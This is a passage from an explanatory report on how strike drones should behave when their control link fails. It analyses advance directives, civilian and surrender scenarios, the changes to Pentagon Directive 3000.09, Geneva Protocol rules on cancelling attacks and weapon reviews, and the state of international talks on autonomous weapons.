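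A team that includes the commander, lawyers and technical experts would first put the system through simulations, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people can follow them. The directive would then record:

- what the system can do and in which terrain and weather
- which missions it may carry out
- the commander's goals and willingness to take risks
- who answers for which functions, including the manufacturer
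- what happens to a damaged system
- what the system must record

If contact returned, the commander would receive that record. Devitt stresses that planners must decide what the system will not do as carefully as what it will do.

Writing a directive before the flight allows more time for judgment, since a planning team can spend days on the rules while a pilot under fire may have a few seconds to judge a target. Devitt also requires that the person signing the directive be properly informed. In medicine, a directive based on misleading or incomplete information carries less weight, because the patient might have chosen differently. By the same reasoning, a commander who signs a directive without knowing how the weapon behaves when jammed has not really authorized what it does.

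The medical comparison also supplies the best objection. Devitt notes a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to produce their intended outcomes, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. War is at least as hard to foresee. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not depart from the agreed rules. This helps only if those rules fit the situation, because following a bad rule exactly does not make a machine safer.

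A directive is also limited to things the drone can detect. In one of Devitt's examples, software reports 95 percent confidence that it sees an enemy truck when the enemy has set out cardboard wheels to fool it. A rule that allows attacks above 90 percent confidence would permit the attack. The chapter describes a method but reports no trial with a real weapon.

### A civilian enters the frame after the lock

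Suppose a drone locks onto a military truck in a village street and loses its link 1 kilometer from the target. Someone standing 60 meters from the truck at that moment can be beside it at impact. If only the command uplink has failed, the operator may see this happen on clear video but be unable to prevent it.

On Work's account, the decision was sound if the person who made it had considered who might come near. The chance that someone arrives late is then a risk the attacker accepted, as with a homing missile or an artillery shell. This standard is reasonable for the eight seconds after a late lock, but harder to defend for 40 seconds in a street where people are walking, since nobody can seriously claim to know who will be there.

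Bode and Watts say an operator would use the abort function if, for example, a non-combatant entered the area. NORDA's test pilot showed that an abort can work after the drone has locked onto its target, but he had a good link and no jamming. Buyers most want terminal guidance for when the link is jammed or lost, and in that situation he could not have aborted the strike.

A directive could require the drone to break off whenever its camera detects a person near the target. The software would have to detect people reliably from a moving drone, and it probably could not tell a villager from a soldier, so troops could protect a truck by standing next to it. A simpler rule would forbid the drone from locking onto targets more than 200 meters away in places where civilians live. A person could then walk only 12 meters between lock and impact, but many drones would lose their link to jamming before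 they got close enough to lock.

### The crew of a locked vehicle surrenders

Suppose the crew hears the drone, stops and climbs out with raised hands. The vehicle still looks the same, so the lock holds and the software detects no problem. An operator with a link could see that the crew was surrendering and would have a legal duty to call off the attack.

The comparison with homing weapons is least useful here. Work would say that the weapon may finish the attack because it was lawful when a person began it. But a submarine crew had no practical way to surrender to an approaching Fido torpedo, while a truck crew has 40 seconds, which is long enough to stop, get out and surrender.

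Bode and Watts' argument fits this case best. They point out that, unlike a person, a weapon that matches sensor data to a target profile cannot show mercy or restraint. They do not claim that soldiers always show either. A pilot may miss a surrendering person's raised hands, distrust the gesture or attack anyway. But once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer show mercy, however well the guidance works.

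Advance instructions are unlikely to restore the ability to accept a surrender after the link is lost. A rule to break off when people leave a vehicle would also spare crews who jump out to hide or fight, and soldiers would soon learn to trigger it by opening the doors when they heard a drone. Recognizing surrender requires understanding what people intend, and Bode and Watts note that even distinguishing civilians from combatants is very hard for software because a person's status depends on context. An army that wants to be able to accept a surrender has to keep the link, for example with fiber-optic cable, or program the drone to abandon the attack when the link fails.

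### The lock slides to another object

If the tracker drifts from the truck to a parked car beside it, the pilot's choice of target and the approval to strike no longer apply, whether or not the link is working, because both covered only the truck. A pilot who can see the video and send commands can notice the error and take over. Without a link, the drone may hit the car while its software still reports a good lock.

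Work's rules do not excuse this strike, because they let a weapon finish an attack on targets that people have designated, and nobody designated the car. Work calls for an investigation of any unintended attack on noncombatants, whose possible causes include misidentification, malfunction and poor testing. An investigator would need to know when the lock moved, but a drone without a working downlink sends back no picture of it. Devitt's requirement that the system keep its own record would help only if the record survived the explosion.

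Advance limits are more useful here than in the surrender case because the drone need not interpret anyone's behavior. Designers can make the tracker drop a weak match and require the drone to break off the attack if the tracked object suddenly changes size or speed. They can also apply Oktenli's rule on what an approval covers. These checks will miss slow drift and sometimes stop a correct attack. However, designers can test how often each happens before anyone uses the weapon, which they cannot do for a commander's general assurance that a person remains in control.

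### Launching into expected jamming

A commander who expects jamming knows before launch that an abort command may not work. Trench Art reports that Ukraine's special operations forces expect their medium-range drones to lose contact at times and plan for it. Jajcay's commanders sometimes ordered flights into near-certain jamming. If the loss of control is foreseeable, whoever orders the flight makes the decision to accept it.

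Suppose, as an invented example, that a civilian comes too close after the lock in one of every 50 attacks, and that operators with a working link always notice in time to abort. If the link lasts to the end in 90 percent of attacks, one attack in 500 hits a civilian. If it lasts in only 30 percent, seven in 500 do. The risk is seven times as high with the same drone, pilot and rules, and the commander can estimate this before takeoff. Real operators will miss some civilians even with a link, which makes the difference smaller. An assessment that counts the abort as a safeguard should still multiply its value by the chance that it will be available.

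The pilot of an FPV drone with target lock still has judgments to make after launch. When the drone takes off, often nobody has yet seen the object it will hit. The pilot has to find that object, identify it and decide whether to lock onto it. The commander has accepted in advance that nobody may be able to stop the attack, but the pilot still decides whether to attack.

If a drone starts searching for targets when its link fails, a commander who launches it into heavy jamming is sending out a weapon that will probably choose its own target. The operator's screen and controls matter little if the commander expects them to stop working on the way. Human control over such a drone should therefore be judged by how the drone behaves in the conditions the commander expects, rather than with a clear signal.

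Devitt uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A pilot who locked correctly and then lost the link could become that person if a civilian dies 40 seconds later. The pilot is responsible for the choice of target and for what the picture showed at the time, but somebody else usually decided whether to fly under known jamming, with a long lock range, in a populated area. A commander who makes that decision can still reduce the danger by waiting, using a cable-guided drone, limiting the distance at which pilots may lock, or setting the drone to abandon the attack when it loses the link.

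## What do law and military policy require when the link is lost?

No treaty in force specifies what a strike drone must do when it loses its control link. The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan and order attacks, and they must allow for foreseeable loss of control. The United States had a written rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from picking new targets after losing communications. The Defense Department dropped the rule in 2023, but a weapon designed to pick new targets in this way still generally needs approval from senior officials.

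### The sentence the Pentagon removed

Directive 3000.09 is the US policy on autonomy in weapons. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), included a rule on link loss for semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on or integrated with an unmanned platform, designers had to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" it would not select and engage anything an authorized operator had not already selected.

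That sentence does not appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the first version on January 25, 2023. The corresponding paragraph now exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are intended to work as autonomous weapons. The new version mentions failing communications only in the glossary, as a possible cause of failure.

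The most detailed public comparisons of the two versions do not explain the deletion. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotates the new text section by section in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), but on this paragraph he comments only on the new wording about modes. Human Rights Watch criticizes other deletions, including several references to "control", but does not discuss this one. An official quoted on the website of DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing program, called the whole revision "a clarification, not a major change."

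The drafters may have thought the new wording made the old sentence unnecessary. In 2012 the sentence was in a list of weapons that could skip senior review, so it mainly set a condition for skipping that review, and senior officials could still approve a weapon that did not meet it. The 2023 wording usually leads to the same result, because a drone designed to choose targets after link loss has an autonomous mode and needs their approval.

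But the 2012 sentence prohibited a behavior, which testers could check for by jamming the weapon, while the 2023 wording depends on how the weapon is intended to work. Suppose a drone loses sight of its truck, looks for it again and attacks a different one. The 2012 sentence required designers to prevent this if communications were down. Under the 2023 wording, a maker could argue that the drone has no autonomous mode because its designers meant it to find the same truck. The directive still requires testing to reduce the risk of unintended attacks, but it no longer specifically addresses this kind.

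### How one fallback can make a weapon autonomous

The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override.

The 2023 version also defines "specific target group", a term that Scharre says had caused considerable confusion. He considers this the most significant clarification in the directive. The term means a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. An operator who sends a drone to attack any truck on a certain road has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense.

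The table applies these definitions to the main link-loss responses. The classifications are inferences from the text rather than Pentagon rulings.

| What the drone does after link loss | Likely effect on its classification | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers, lands, returns or disarms | None | Not for this response |
| Finishes an attack on a locked target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attacks vehicles in one convoy the operator selected | Semi-autonomous, if it can tell that convoy from others | No |
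| Looks again for a lost target | Depends on whether designers intended it to accept other targets | Unclear |
| Searches for any vehicle of a given class | Autonomous | Yes, unless an exception or waiver applies |

The review covers weapons with an autonomous mode, even if they also have a semi-autonomous one. A drone therefore needs approval if its software is designed to start a search when a timeout expires, even if an operator controls it throughout every normal flight. The same applies to an existing weapon that gains this ability through a software update.

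The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes homing munitions that lock on to a target after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. This condition works for a missile that arrives soon after launch, but it is harder to apply to a slow drone.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover. According to the article, it is uncertain whether the drones may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. In 20 minutes at 30 kilometers an hour, a tank could have driven 10 kilometers and be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometers.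 If the link has failed, the commander cannot tell the drones which tanks to attack.

Some weapons can attack on their own, but armed forces use them as semi-autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril could carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still has to decide whether to engage. The article attributes this restraint to both the system's design and standard procedure. After the link is lost, only the limits built into the design still restrain the drone.

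Some FPV drones may fall outside the directive. It does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones (Congressional Research Service, 2026). This exemption could cover a drone that a pilot steers into its target through a fiber-optic cable. Adding target lock would probably bring such a drone within the directive, because software would then do some of the guiding.

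### What the weapon must do without new instructions

The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must end the attack or get new operator input before continuing. The 2012 version of the policy had a similar rule for time but not for area. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

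A drone that has lost its link cannot get new input, so it has to end the attack if it cannot stay within the limits its commander set. Suppose a commander allows an attack within ten minutes and inside a square 3 kilometers on each side. A drone that loses its link after locking onto a truck may continue, but it has to break off if the truck drives out of the square. To do that, it needs to track its own position. If jamming has made that position uncertain by 500 meters, a cautious designer would keep the drone at least that far inside every edge, which would shrink the usable area from 9 square kilometers to 4.

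The directive sets no maximum for either limit. An hour-long search over hundreds of square kilometers could comply if the commander intended it and the weapon had passed its review. Losing the link doesn't automatically end a weapon's permission to attack.

Both versions list jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, and designers have to minimize the probability and consequences of such failures. The 2023 version adds that this means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Designers don't have to reduce the risk to the lowest possible level "by never engaging targets", so they don't have to make every jammed drone abandon its attack. The text gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

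Human Rights Watch objects that it may be right for a weapon without meaningful human control never to attack. It also points out that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons were robust and now only has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they are. Scharre agrees that the new requirement is softer.

Another change could affect how the Pentagon classifies a strike that jamming has diverted. The 2012 definition of an "unintended engagement" covered force that resulted in damage to people or objects that operators did not mean to target. The 2023 definition covers force "against" such people or objects. If a drone aimed at a bridge hits an apartment block, the old wording clearly applies, but under the new wording someone could argue that the operators used force only against the bridge. A Pentagon official said at a briefing that Human Rights Watch attended that the change was meant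 to broaden the definition. The practical difference may be small, because the new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

### Senior review, its exceptions and the waiver

Three officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that testing includes possible enemy actions. A modified version of an approved weapon needs another review if, for example, the expected countermeasures have changed substantially. Adapting a drone to much heavier jamming could therefore require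 a new approval.

The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that target only equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

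Only the first exemption is likely to cover a strike drone. The two exemptions for defensive weapons also require a design that lets an operator intervene, which the operator cannot do while the link is down.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Under the 2012 version, three officials together could request a waiver. Now any one of four officials can, and Scharre calls the provision "an escape clause". The 2012 version also stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The current version omits that statement, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews, and the waiver does not apply to it. Even with a waiver, a weapon that cannot stay within its time and area limits must end the attack or get new input.

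It is unclear how strictly the Pentagon applies these requirements. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required senior review, according to Human Rights Watch. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the new version, the Pentagon declined to comment on any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether officials have ever approved or rejected a drone that searches for targets after link loss.

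The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which US officials have called a flexible standard, and sets out how to approve weapons that select their own targets. It does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Defense Department official told NOTUS in 2026 that, under the directive, one "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

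### The revision ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle of this kind. The update was still pending on July 24, when Just Security published its article. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued it since, so the 2023 version remains the latest available.

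The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody on the ground can do either while a drone's link is down. A strict reading would make it difficult to approve a drone that searches for targets without a link, though onboard checks that end the attack when something goes wrong would be enough under a looser one.

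Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire. Gallego warned that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents. A predictable link-loss response carries the same danger. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliability, and suggested that Congress could pass a law defining the human role in decisions about force.

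According to NOTUS, a Senate defense bill would prohibit the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but does not define that judgment. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a committee approved the bill, but committee approval does not make it law.

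### The duty to cancel an attack

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Defense Department, whereas the law of armed conflict applies to every side in a war. The most detailed treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, but accepts many of the same basic rules as customary law.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods. They may not launch the attack if they should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

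Article 57 also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, has special protection, or cannot be attacked without excessive civilian harm. The wording makes no exception for a broken link. But the United Kingdom declared when it ratified the protocol in 1998 that this duty applies only to people who have the authority to cancel the attack and are practically able to do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross's study of customary law likewise describes a duty to do everything feasible to cancel.

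On this reading, an operator who sees a child walk up to the truck on clear video but cannot send a command does not break the law by failing to abort. The operator would still have to keep trying if there were a realistic chance of restoring the link in time.

The person who ordered the flight still had to take precautions beforehand, and a commander who expects jamming can foresee that nobody may be able to cancel the attack after launch. Suppose the target is a truck in a village 10 kilometers away, and the unit has both a drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable and a radio-controlled drone with target lock. If both would probably hit the truck, a commander who chose the radio drone would struggle to show that they had taken all feasible precautions. At 100 kilometers, the cable drone is not an option. The commander would then have to consider other precautions, such as attacking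 when the truck is on an open road, and call off the mission if the expected civilian harm is still excessive.

Article 57 does not ban weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells. This is a good argument for allowing a drone to finish the last few seconds of an attack. It is less convincing for a drone that will search for an hour, because the people who launch it cannot verify a target the drone has not yet found. They can verify only what kinds of objects are likely to be in the area. Whether that satisfies Article 57 is one of the main legal disagreements about autonomous weapons, and the answer probably depends on the area. Checking the area may be almost as good as checking the target in a desert that contains only enemy armor, but it is much less adequate on a road that civilians use.

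### Reviewing the weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. According to the Red Cross commentary, reviewers should consider how they expect, at the time of the review, that the weapon will normally be used.

Normal use of a drone sent to the front in Ukraine includes flying under jamming, so a review that examines only its behavior with a good link is incomplete. Reviewers also need to know what triggers the link-loss response, what the drone may attack afterward, and how accurately it flies if it loses satellite navigation too.

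Software makes it harder to decide when a weapon is new. An update could turn a drone that lands after link loss into one that searches for trucks, without visibly changing the aircraft. Article 36 does not specify how large a change calls for another review. The US directive is clearer, since it requires a legal review when the military modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. States do not have to publish their Article 36 reviews, so outsiders usually cannot check whether the reviewers considered jamming.

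### Mines and torpedoes that must become harmless

An older treaty does contain a rule for weapons that have left human control. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which regulates naval mines and torpedoes, has three requirements:

- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
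- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

The convention does not apply to drones, but some drone failures closely resemble the ones it covers. By analogy, a drone searching without a link could keep a live warhead for a limited time, like a drifting mine. A drone that has lost its locked target would have to disarm at once, like a torpedo that has missed. A drone still following the target its operator chose could finish the attack, just as a torpedo may stay armed until it misses.

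The analogy has technical and military limits. A torpedo can sink after it misses, but a disarmed drone still falls on whatever is below, and its fuse may not be able to return to a safe state. In an hour, a drone flying at 60 kilometers an hour could reach a town far outside the area its crew intended, so a drone version of the rule would need a limit in minutes and probably a geographic boundary too. Armies would object that an enemy could then disarm their drones by jamming them. This objection matters less for a drifting mine, which has no link to jam.

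The convention still shows that states once agreed to make weapons safe after control ended, instead of relying only on the judgment of whoever released them.

### Who answers for a diverted strike?

If jamming pushes a drone off course and it kills people in an apartment block, state responsibility and individual responsibility are separate legal questions.

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation, even if nobody can identify the person at fault. Whether a stray strike is a violation depends on whether the attackers took feasible precautions and had reason to expect excessive harm, so missing a military target does not prove one by itself. An army that keeps sending drones with poor navigation into a heavily jammed city will find it harder to argue that each stray hit was unforeseeable.

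Convicting a person of a war crime usually requires proof of intent or knowledge. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers, for example, intentionally directing an attack against civilians, or launching one while knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A pilot who locked onto a military truck and then lost the link has probably done neither. A commander who ordered the launch despite knowing the drone was likely to hit homes could be much easier to convict.

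Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be liable for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine does not fit drones well, because a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would normally have to examine the commander's own decision to launch. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether a commander who approved an attack on one tank formation could be held responsible for unlawful strikes after the formation scattered.

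The defender also has duties under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, which requires parties to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. A city that jams incoming drones should therefore consider where they are likely to come down. With ordinary jamming, the main responsibility stays with the side that launched a warhead at the city. Spoofing can be different, because a defender who uses false positions to steer a drone toward a particular place has partly chosen where it will explode. A defender who steered it toward a residential street when an empty field was available would have to justify the choice.

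The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. That leaves open how to divide responsibility among a pilot who chose the target, a commander who accepted the jamming and an official who approved the link-loss response.

### What governments have agreed so far

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security reported that July that the talks had not reached their main goals, partly because governments disagree about definitions. The expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. No protocol on autonomous weapons is in force yet, and any that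 comes out of the talks will bind only the states that accept it.

More than 70 countries already supported a treaty when Human Rights Watch compared the two US directives. The organization wants to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. The first ban might not cover a drone that searches for targets only after link loss, because its maker could argue that the drone is by nature under human control and searches only in an emergency. To rule out that argument, a treaty would have to classify weapons by every mode they have, as the US directive does for senior review.

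The United States has opposed negotiating new international law and prefers voluntary commitments. Russia argues that existing law is sufficient, and it voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. Close allies also use different standards. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law.

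Neither Russia nor Ukraine is known to have published a rule on what its drones may attack after losing the link. In Ukraine, the First Corps Azov reserves the decision to strike for operators, while the government has tested systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Directive 3000.09 governs the Pentagon's own weapons and requires US approval for international sales and transfers, but it does not regulate how a foreign army uses the drones it receives, so it does not cover Ukraine's use of the US-built Hornet.

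Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's report that month, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans always involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The wording would also leave open the hardest case, in which a commander launches a drone that will choose its own truck to strike an hour later. A government could claim that a person is involved in that decision, just as one is when an operator locks a drone onto a truck.
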